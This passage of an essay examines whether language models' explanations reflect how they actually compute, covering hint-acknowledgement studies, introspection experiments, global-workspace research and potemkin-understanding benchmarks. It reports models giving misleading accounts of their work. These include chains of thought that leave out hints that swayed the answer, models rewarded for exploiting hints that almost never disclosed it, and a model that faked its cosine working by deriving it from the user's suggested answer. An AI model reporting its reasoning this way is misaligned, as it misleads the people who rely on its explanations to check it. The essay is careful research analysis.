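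In Wernicke's aphasia, which usually results from damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe, people speak fluently and with normal rhythm but understand little of what others say. They use many wrong or invented words, often without noticing. This shows that people can remain fluent after losing comprehension. The condition is a poor comparison for chatbots, however, because a listener soon realises that the speech makes little sense, while a chatbot's answers are mostly apt.

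### Why we trust speech anyway

Despite such cases, speech is usually good evidence of what a person can do. A mechanic who can explain why an engine misfires has normally learned the words while repairing engines. If she had only memorised a paragraph, two or three unexpected questions would expose her, because nobody can memorise answers to everything a customer might ask.

A language model has been trained on a vast number of explanations by people who repair engines, so it can answer many of the customer's questions without whatever ability the mechanic acquired in the workshop. Its answers are still evidence, since some questions will be new to the model too, but we can't assume that saying and doing go together in models just because they do in mechanics. The stockings study suggests that we should be careful even when people describe how they reached an answer.

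### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The second depends on a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9. Researchers can compare these pathways with the model's own account of how it added the numbers.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was the method children learn at school: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in the longer conversation and found the same features as before. The model had learned to explain addition from texts by people who carry the one, but it had learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions, and nothing in training made its explanation match its method. Like the shoppers' explanations, the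 model's repeats the usual account of how people do such things.

This was one sum in one model, and the tracing method reveals only part of what a network does. Still, the model could add, even in unfamiliar contexts, though it misdescribed how it did so. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

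In another problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the tracing indicated that it had found this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, it arrived at those instead. In a comparable problem that needed the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 whatever answer the user suggested. The cosine case was worse than the addition of 36 and 59, where the model used one method and described another, because as far as the tracing shows, the model didn't calculate the cosine at all.

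### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a model's features takes a lot of effort, so most studies use a simpler test that resembles Maier's. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought acknowledges this:

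acknowledgement rate = (switches whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) ÷ (switches to the hinted answer)

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models with six types of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

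Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly released weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. They also varied with the type of hint, averaging only 53.9 per cent for sycophantic hints, which invite the model to agree with the user.

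These numbers look much better than those of 2025, but they depend on how researchers grade the chains. Three methods of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on sycophantic hints two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. A single rate for a model can also hide large differences between types of hint: Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

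It is also debatable whether leaving out the hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a chain may mention the hint only in a final check, even though the hint didn't affect the reasoning. Suppose a colleague tells a detective that the gardener did it, and she goes back to the evidence and finds the gardener's footprints. If she explains her conclusion by the footprints alone, her account is incomplete but may be entirely true. The shoppers' explanations were worse, because there was no difference in quality to report, but the acknowledgement rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

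Another method is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the final answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting chains short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on the altered part. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

Chains of thought also acknowledge hints far more often than answers do, at about 87.5 per cent compared with 28.6 per cent in Young's keyword search. Young thinks that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in more detail. "Suppress" may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of what came before it, and a keyword search doesn't distinguish chains that describe the hint as an influence from those that only mention it. But someone who reads only the answer will usually not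 find out that there was a hint.

### Right label, wrong petals

An explanation can also be wrong about its subject. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, gave four models a few labelled pictures and asked them to classify a new one. In preliminary experiments, they noticed that a model could name a flower's species correctly but give the wrong number of petals in its explanation, though they don't report how often this happened. A woman may recognise her neighbour at once and be wrong about the colour of his eyes, which suggests that she doesn't recognise him by his eyes.

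The study did measure whether having to explain makes the labels worse. The models were right 93.8 per cent of the time when they gave only a label, and 90.1 per cent when they also had to justify it in description logic, a formal language for defining classes. Most of this drop comes from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1 to 83.0 per cent. The average for the other three fell by less than a point. When the models explained their labels in ordinary sentences, they averaged about 93.6 per cent, almost the same as with labels alone. The drop therefore mostly reflects one small model's trouble with a formal notation rather than a general effect of explaining.

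Another language model scored the explanations on whether they picked out features that separate the chosen class from its rivals. Higher scores tended to accompany correct labels, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for everything except description logic. This could mean that a model that finds the right evidence can usually describe it. However, the scoring model was given both the picture and the chosen label, so it may have given an explanation a lower score because the label was wrong.

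### Reports of implanted thoughts

Models also produce claims about their own states. These are hard to check because models are trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by creating the state first. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations after requests such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern for each word. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added a pattern to its activations as it answered.

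It matters that Lindsey asked whether the model detected something. If the only question had been what the model was thinking about, the added pattern might have produced the correct answer by making the word "bread" more likely, without any self-knowledge. To report detecting something before it has mentioned bread, the model needs some internal sign that its activations are unusual.

With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The patterns weren't simply making the model more agreeable, because it didn't start saying "yes" when Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no". When Lindsey left out the explanation at the start and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2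 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for "bread" before the filled-in word, the model was more likely to say it had meant it, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the word didn't have this effect. So the model's claim to have meant the word depended on an earlier internal state, unlike the shoppers' explanations, but its reason was as invented as theirs.

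Later studies confirm that models can detect injections but cast doubt on how well they can identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the result in large open-source models and found that these could often detect that something had happened but couldn't reliably identify what. Their guesses tended to be common words for concrete things, such as "apple". In Lindsey's study, a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported a thought when there was none, most often naming "apple" and "elephant". These models are like Mandler's bus passenger, who is sure that he has seen the man before but can't say who he is.

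These reports depend heavily on training. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when a model was acting as the assistant that post-training had taught it to be. The base models in Lindsey's study were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model that learned to report injected concepts and could then name some it hadn't met during that training, such as "volcano". A report learned through training can still be real self-knowledge. Children also have to learn from adults how to say that they are hungry, and what counts is whether they say it because they are. A better reason for caution is that a model can notice an injected concept without knowing how it adds numbers.

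### Which states a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which suggests why models can report some of their states and not others. They looked for activations that put a model in a position to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. For each layer *l*, they calculated how a small change in the activations *h*ₗ affects the final activations, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token:

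*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*ₗ

The average covers the current position and all later ones, over a thousand texts. Averaging over many texts removes effects that occur in only one of them. The researchers' method, which they call the Jacobian lens, applies *J*ₗ to a model's activations and converts the result into scores for words, as the last layer does. This gives a list of the words those activations generally lead to.

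When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was high on the list of words read from its activations just before it answered. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" in the activations with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. They then split the model's representations of several concepts into a part built from a few of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping in the word part of another concept put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder instead.

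Gurnee and colleagues defined the directions by their effect on words, so, as they acknowledge, some connection with speech was bound to appear. The same directions also matter for steps the model never writes down, which is more surprising. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" was on the model's list, though the word appears nowhere in the text. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, this kind of swap produced the predicted new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

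For other tasks, the model used the same information without these directions. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. It then described the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar for all eight passages.

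They also used text broken into lines of equal width. The model wrapped its own continuation at about the right place, though nothing about the line's length appeared on its list of words. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared on the list and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but didn't change where it broke the lines. Asking D.B. about what he saw, by contrast, didn't make him aware of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), written for general readers, compares the distinction between the model's two kinds of processing to that between planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture.

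After researchers suppressed the strongest word directions at every position, the model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones and acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones about as well as before. But its accuracy on problems like the one about the spider fell almost to zero in the strongest version of the test. At least in the review and sentence tasks, discriminating doesn't seem to require information in a form the model could put into words.

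This might also explain the false account of 36 plus 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. A model might truthfully report that it reached 21 and then 42, but be unable to report how it added 4 and 17, and describe the method taught in school instead. The researchers did not ask the model, so this is speculation. The lens also finds only concepts that the model can name with a single token, and the main results come from one company's models.

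### When a false account counts against the ability

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether "He is honest, because he says so himself" begs the question, and explains that it checked whether the conclusion was among the premises. It can't have reached its answer that way, because the conclusion isn't among the premises and the check would have led it to answer "no".

The model's false account of its method hardly matters if we want to know whether it discriminates circular arguments from others. We can test it on more arguments, including the one about the left-handed man, and a good score would still count as evidence whatever the model says about its method. The false account would show only that the model doesn't know how it tells the arguments apart, just as most people don't know how they recognise a face.

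A false account counts against an ability if the account was our main reason for believing the model had it. The working made the answer to the cosine problem impressive. Once we know that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, we have no reason left to think it can calculate such cosines. Similarly, an examiner may suspect a student of copying if her working couldn't have produced her answer. The student might still know how to solve the problem, but she'd have to show it in some other way.

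The explanation may also contain a mistake about the subject, as with the petals. If someone thinks an argument begs the question only when it repeats its conclusion word for word, the fault is in her understanding of the fallacy rather than in her self-knowledge. The fault is limited if she goes on to classify other arguments correctly.

A model's stated reasons matter when it judges something, because a verdict has to depend on reasons. Suppose a model gives an essay a low mark and the stated reason is that the argument is circular, but the mark is low because the user had called the essay weak. If the writer repairs the argument and the user's opinion stays the same, the mark will stay the same too. The stated reason didn't affect the mark, so we have little ground for saying that the model judged the essay by its argument. To find this out, we'd have to repair the argument and ask for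 a new mark, because asking for the model's reasons again wouldn't show whether they affected the mark.

A judge doesn't have to be right about what caused her verdict. She may misremember which piece of evidence first convinced her and still reverse the verdict when the evidence she now relies on turns out to be forged.

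## Models that state a rule correctly and misapply it

A model can state a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to write in it, produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it agreed that they didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this potemkin understanding, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

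People misapply rules too, and Kant's regress implies that a rule never supplies the skill of applying it. But Mancoridis and colleagues think that models combine right and wrong answers in ways no person would, and that exams designed for people therefore can't show what a model understands.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

A teacher can use a few questions to test whether a pupil understands haikus, because people misunderstand them in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku he writes.

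Mancoridis and colleagues express this idea formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

*f* : *X* → {0, 1}

that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, so its other members are the human misreadings. A keystone is a minimal set of strings, *S*, for which the following holds:

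if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, a person who gets every question in the keystone right must have the correct interpretation.

Suppose people misread "begging the question" in only two ways. Some think it means raising a question, and others think the conclusion must appear among the premises. Two items would then form a keystone. One is a sound argument that raises an interesting question, which people with the first misreading would wrongly accept as an example. The other is "He is honest, because he says so himself", which people with the second misreading would wrongly reject.

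Suppose a model accepts any argument that contains the words "because he says so himself". It gets both items right, but it also accepts "He is left-handed, because he says so himself". The model passes a test that would be conclusive for a person, because people don't make this particular misreading. Mancoridis and colleagues call the left-handed argument a potemkin for this model, meaning a string that the model misinterprets even though it answered the keystone correctly.

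If *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that models might have, keystones are valid tests for models when *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. This condition is stricter than necessary, because models don't have to be capable of every human misreading. It is enough that every misreading a model might have is one a human might also have.

A more serious difficulty is that the framework doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstanding. A chess teacher who overlooks a pinned piece still understands what a pin is, but the interpretation we would infer from her answers differs from *f*\*. By that standard, hardly anyone would understand anything. So before treating a model's wrong answer as evidence of a non-human misreading, we have to rule out that the model has the competence but performed badly. A model whose answers vary from run to run also doesn't have a single function *f*.

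### From definitions to uses

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves, counting 94.2 per cent as correct.

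The models then used the concepts in three ways. They classified examples, for instance by saying whether a pair of words was a slant rhyme. They generated examples under constraints, such as a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy. They also edited examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples for the classification task. For the biases, the models read online forum posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. Psychologists had already decided which biases the writers showed.

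The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly. Because guessing gets half of all two-choice questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate for classification, so that a rate of 1 always means performance no better than chance:

potemkin rate for classification = 2 × share of wrong answers

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
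|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The models classified 72.5 per cent of the examples correctly. The figure of 0.55 is double their error rate of 27.5 per cent, so it doesn't mean that they got most of the examples wrong. One way to interpret it is to imagine a model that knows 45 per cent of the answers and tosses a coin for the other 55 per cent, which would produce the same score. Real models don't guess this way, and signal detection theory shows that a single error rate can't separate a poor ability to tell the categories apart from a bias towards answering "yes" or "no".

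The averages also combine very different results across subjects. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 per cent of the game-theory examples but 41 per cent of the forum posts. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to construct a game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed when writing an example of a bias. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the editing rate is weak evidence about poems or biases.

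### Marking their own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly but misapplies it may have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or it may treat the concept differently on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's answer conflicted with what it had been asked to write.

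GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it was inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly as high, at 0.61, and in game theory it was inconsistent slightly more often than chance. But o3-mini, which writes a chain of thought, scored 0.03, or about 1.5 per cent inconsistency. The average for all nine models was 0.22.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. This conclusion fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which got 23.5 per cent of the classification questions wrong and failed 39 per cent of the generation tasks, but had an incoherence score of only 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 may have consistently misunderstood some concepts, or it may have understood them well enough to handle its own simple examples but not the researchers' harder ones.

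A second self-marking test gave very different results. After answering a standard benchmark question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers in a separate query. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had been told to insert a subtle error. On the same doubled scale, the average was 0.62, and o3-mini, which had been almost perfectly consistent in the other test, scored 0.66.

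In one case, Claude asked itself how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound, because the test misses every case in which a model gives a wrong answer and accepts it. But the test can also count a mismatch when the model understands the concept. If the model tries to insert an error but leaves the answer correct, it is right to accept the answer when grading, yet the test counts this against it.

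### Would people do better?

The main claim compares models with people, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. They say the tasks are not too hard and support this with selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. These examples show that some of the errors are strange, but not how often people who can define a concept would fail at the same tasks.

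Some of the tasks look hard even for people who understand the concept. One asks for a three-by-three game with no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). An economist who understands Pareto optimality might need several attempts. A literary task could ask for an analogy about gratitude that contains the word "gravity" and no adjectives, and a writer who understands analogies could fail at that. A majority of three psychologists decided the label for each forum post, so a model could lose a mark for agreeing with the one who dissented.

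Definitions are also doubtful keystones, because students can recite them without being able to use them. Training data contains many definitions of haikus and sunk costs, so models can probably recite them at least as well as students can. If models produced their definitions this way, the gap between defining a concept and using it is real, but teachers often see the same gap in their students.

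Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that one definition may not be enough. In a simulation, they added correct classifications to the keystone and checked whether models that passed this longer test answered all ten further questions correctly. The longer keystones helped only modestly. However, this is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with random errors, would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

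Changing a definition and asking a model whether it is still correct gives some idea of whether the model has done more than memorise it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) did this with technical terms and found 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. In one falsified definition, a standby element takes over "when a failure occurs", without specifying that the failure must be in the primary element. Models that reason before answering sometimes accepted this kind of definition when a model without reasoning rejected it. Some mentioned the problem in their reasoning and accepted the definition anyway. A charitable human reader might also fill in the missing phrase, so accepting such a definition isn't always a sign of ignorance. But it suggests that a model can accept a familiar definition without relying much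 on its actual wording.

Most of the seven models in the main experiment date from 2024, and the self-marking results suggest that models with a chain of thought behave differently. A better test would use newer models and rules that don't appear in any textbook.

### One rule, five uses

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) designed such a test in *PotARCin*, using puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the collection on which ConceptARC is modelled. The solver has to infer the rule from a few pairs of input and output grids, so it can't rely on a textbook definition. It may still have seen the puzzles before, because all 400 are public and at least one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, was reportedly trained on them.

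For each puzzle, the models had to use the rule in five further ways, each in a new conversation:

- Definition: write a Python program that carries out the rule.
- Classification: decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule, with all five decisions correct.
- Constrained generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing it too much.
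- Inversion: work backwards from an output grid to an input that would produce it.

The table gives the results for the standard puzzle and for all five uses together. Its last column, the independence baseline, is the score to expect if success at one use were unrelated to success at another.

| Model | Standard puzzle | All five uses | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
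| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |

The scores for all five uses are 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the standard scores. Much of this drop is arithmetic, because anyone who has to pass five tests will pass them all less often than any one of them. To get the baseline for GPT-5.4, we multiply its success rates for the five uses in the order listed above:

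0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.340

Its actual score of 46.6 per cent is higher, and the other four models also scored above their baselines. We would expect this if some puzzles are easier than others, because a model that handles an easy puzzle in one way will probably handle it in the other ways too. Kimi is the clearest example of how little we can conclude from the drop alone. It did slightly or much better on each of the five uses than on the standard puzzle, yet its combined score is about 25 points lower.

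More attempts give a model more chances to fail, so Beger and colleagues tried to control for this by keeping the number of attempts equal. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and ran each test ten more times. Trying the five different tests once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent when a typical single test was tried five times. They infer that varied questions find failures that repetition would miss.

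That is useful advice for anyone designing a test, but it doesn't show that the model's grasp of the rule is inconsistent. Varied questions are more likely to expose a failure, on average, than repeated ones whenever some uses are harder than others. Suppose a model always succeeds at four uses and succeeds at the fifth half the time. Testing each use once exposes a failure 50 per cent of the time. Testing the hard use five times exposes one 97 per cent of the time, but repeating any of the others never does, so the average for repetition is only 19 per cent. If attempts are independent, the average for repetition can never be higher than the figure for variety.

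Constrained generation was the least stable use in this experiment. Without it, the figures were 15.0 per cent for variety and 14.4 per cent for repetition, so most of the apparent advantage came from that one task.

The researchers also made 50 new puzzles, of which the models solved 17 to 64 per cent in the standard format and 1 to 8 per cent in all five ways. These low scores are weaker evidence of misapplied rules than they seem, because the models mostly did not state the rule correctly. No model wrote a correct program for more than 25 per cent of the new puzzles, and most of the failed programs had the wrong rule rather than a coding fault.

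### After a correct definition

The relevant cases are those in which a model wrote a correct program but also gave a wrong answer. Beger and colleagues ran the program on the same grids and checked whether its result matched the model's other answer. On the public puzzles, the two agreed 99.1 per cent of the time when the answer was right, but only 21.1 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They take the second figure as direct evidence of something like potemkin understanding, because the models contradicted rules they had formulated correctly.

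But a wrong answer nearly always contradicts a correct rule. If a program correctly computes that a pair of grids breaks the rule, and the model's answer is that the pair follows it, the model's answer must differ from the program's. Someone who knows arithmetic but makes one slip in a long addition also contradicts the rules she knows. Agreement of 21.1 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the models were inconsistent.

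A wrong answer can agree with a "correct" program only because "correct" here means that the program worked on the puzzle's own examples. Such a program can still differ from the intended rule on an unusual grid. If the model's answer on that grid follows its program, the model was consistent but had a slightly wrong rule. This seems to have been common when models supplied the grids themselves, since about half of the wrong inversions agreed with the program.

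It is more informative to ask how often models made mistakes after writing a correct program. The counts that Beger and colleagues report give these error rates for the five models together:

| Use | Public puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, per pair of grids | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Constrained generation | 16.0% | 39.8% |
| Inversion | 10.1% | 30.5% |

The models therefore usually applied a rule correctly once they had formulated it, at least on the public puzzles. Error rates on the new puzzles were much higher, but they are based on only 128 attempts each at generation and inversion. The models also differed widely. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 misclassified 2.8 per cent of the pairs after giving a correct definition, and MiniMax misclassified 16.6 per cent.

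These rates still include ordinary slips. Writing a program for a rule is a different task from applying the rule by hand to a grid with dozens of cells, and the models couldn't run their programs. They also mostly worked at low reasoning effort, which can affect scores a great deal. Claude's combined score on the public puzzles fell from 37.6 to 21.8 per cent when the researchers removed its thinking budget.

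We don't know how well people would solve these puzzles backwards or turn them into programs. For each new puzzle, the researchers checked informally that at least one team member other than its author could solve it, usually after showing it to two or three of them. That check covered only the standard format, and a puzzle that a person can solve in that format may still be difficult in the other two.

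### Definitions in the prompt

In these experiments, the models supplied their own definitions. Researchers can also put a definition in the prompt and see whether it changes what the model does. In the fallacy experiment by Papadopulos and colleagues, correct definitions made little difference, but the models could have done well without using them, because they already associated the names with the right fallacies.

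In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped definitions between labels to separate each label's name from its definition. One of their four tasks was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After a swap, the definition of "contradiction" might appear beside the label "entailment". They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for chance and negative when answers tend to be wrong.

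GPT-4 scored 0.83 on this task when each label had its own definition, and averaged 0.74 when the definitions were swapped. A model that followed the swapped definitions exactly would have scored below 0, because it would usually have chosen a label the researchers counted as wrong. GPT-4 seems to have relied mostly on the usual meanings of the labels. On hate speech, its score fell from 0.42 to 0.27, so the definitions had more influence there, but it still scored above chance.

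A sensible person who finds "contradiction" defined as "entailment" may assume a misprint and use the words in the normal way, so this result isn't necessarily a failure to understand. When the researchers gave GPT-4 plainly wrong definitions for the same task, it declined to answer. The result still shows that a prompt can contain a definition that doesn't determine how the model classifies.

Mohammadi and colleagues also found that better explanations didn't always come with better classifications. When they gave GPT-4 definitions and worked examples for the hate-speech task, its explanation score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but its classification score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. They suggest that explaining and classifying depend on partly distinct subsystems.

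The score for explanations, however, measures how many words they share with reference explanations. A model given worked examples can therefore score higher by imitating their wording, without reasoning any better. In other conditions, the explanation and classification scores rose together. With definitions generated from similar posts, Llama 3's score for explaining mental-health posts rose from 0.04 to 0.40, and its score for classifying them rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Mohammadi and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings, which they recommend for future work.

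### Correct steps, wrong answer

A model can also state something correctly and misapply it within a single response. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified a quantity as the average for a layer, then used it in the calculation as though it were the flow through the surface. The study also changed one condition in problems that models had solved, so that the usual method no longer applied. The weakest of nine configurations failed 36 per cent of these altered problems and the strongest 3 per cent. Capability evidently helps, but even some strong configurations failed the clearest of these problems.

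Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found errors that are harder to explain. They invented names for logical operators and defined each with a table, so that "A BLIF B", for example, is true only when A and B are both true. The models then had to evaluate long expressions in which each step used the result of the one before. On seven-step expressions, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 problems. In all 31, every step of its written working was correct and the working ended in "True", but the model answered "False".

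When Rao and colleagues showed these chains to Claude in new conversations and asked for the value at the last step, it read off the right one every time. This differs from GPT-4o's failure to rhyme, because here the model applied the rule correctly at every step and only stated the result wrongly.

Rao and colleagues attribute the failure to models generating text one token at a time. Their results don't establish this, since the same process produced the correct steps, and at eight steps the model was right at least 97.5 per cent of the time in each group of operators. All the errors went from "True" to "False", so a bias towards "False" may have contributed. The standard prompt may also have contributed, because it told models to answer with only "True" or "False", and Claude wrote out its working despite that instruction.

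With another prompt, Claude had to look up each row of the table, write down each result and finish with the answer. On a fresh set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors with the standard prompt and none with this one. This shows Claude could do the task, but the new prompt changed both the working and where the final answer went, so we can't tell which change helped.

The study also found a more ordinary failure, in which a model doesn't work through the steps. GPT-4o mostly answered two-step problems in a few words. With an operator called TARN, which is true only when both inputs are false, it was right 36 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. In a smaller follow-up, it got 33 per cent right with the standard prompt and 100 per cent when asked to show its reasoning. The table defining TARN was in the prompt both times, so the low score came from how GPT-4o answered rather than an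 inability to apply the rule.

### Separate pathways for explaining and doing

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that such failures come from the design of language models. Zhang reports that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9, yet gave flawless instructions for comparing decimals. Zhang proposes that models learn to explain procedures and to carry them out along separate pathways, and that next-token prediction gives them no way to connect the two. Zhang compares this separation to a split brain. The paper uses "comprehension" to mean the ability to explain a procedure, which is closer to articulating than to understanding in the sense used here.

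Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems in three ways. The first version explained the method, as in "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts". The second gave the equation, as in "56 × 76 = 4256". The third put the same calculation into a story, such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day. Zhang ran all three versions through LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, and compared the resulting vectors. The explanations formed a separate cluster, while the equations and stories lay closer together.

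This is weak evidence for separate pathways. Instructions and equations differ in vocabulary, length and style, so we should expect almost any language model to represent them differently, just as Laubrock's probes could separate texts that differed in their words. The sentences also already contained results such as "4256", so the model didn't have to calculate them, and the vectors don't show where or how it would have done the multiplication. Zhang didn't test whether damaging one region would spare the other, and acknowledges that the method used to draw the clusters may not capture all the relevant structure.

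There is better evidence that a model can use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to perform it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues traced a method different from the one in the model's explanation. But the answer was correct, so separate mechanisms don't have to lead to failure.

When a model writes out its working, each step becomes input for the next, so Zhang's claim that nothing connects explanation with execution is too strong for models that do this. GPT-4o's improvement with TARN suggests that the steps it wrote influenced its answer. Zhang's own example also suggests a connection, because Claude Sonnet 4 compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly when it used them to explain how to compare decimals.

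Zhang limits the argument to models without tools or explicit reasoning aids, and treats written steps as a way around the problem rather than a solution to it. That distinction is reasonable when testing whether a model can do arithmetic in a single pass, but less reasonable when testing whether it can apply a rule, since we accept that a bookkeeper can do long division even if she needs paper.

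## Which evidence would tell the capacities apart

Right answers can be as hard to interpret as GPT-4o's wrong answers about TARN. There are also two philosophical arguments for a stronger claim, that no amount of good behaviour could settle what lies behind it.

### A machine with every reply on tape

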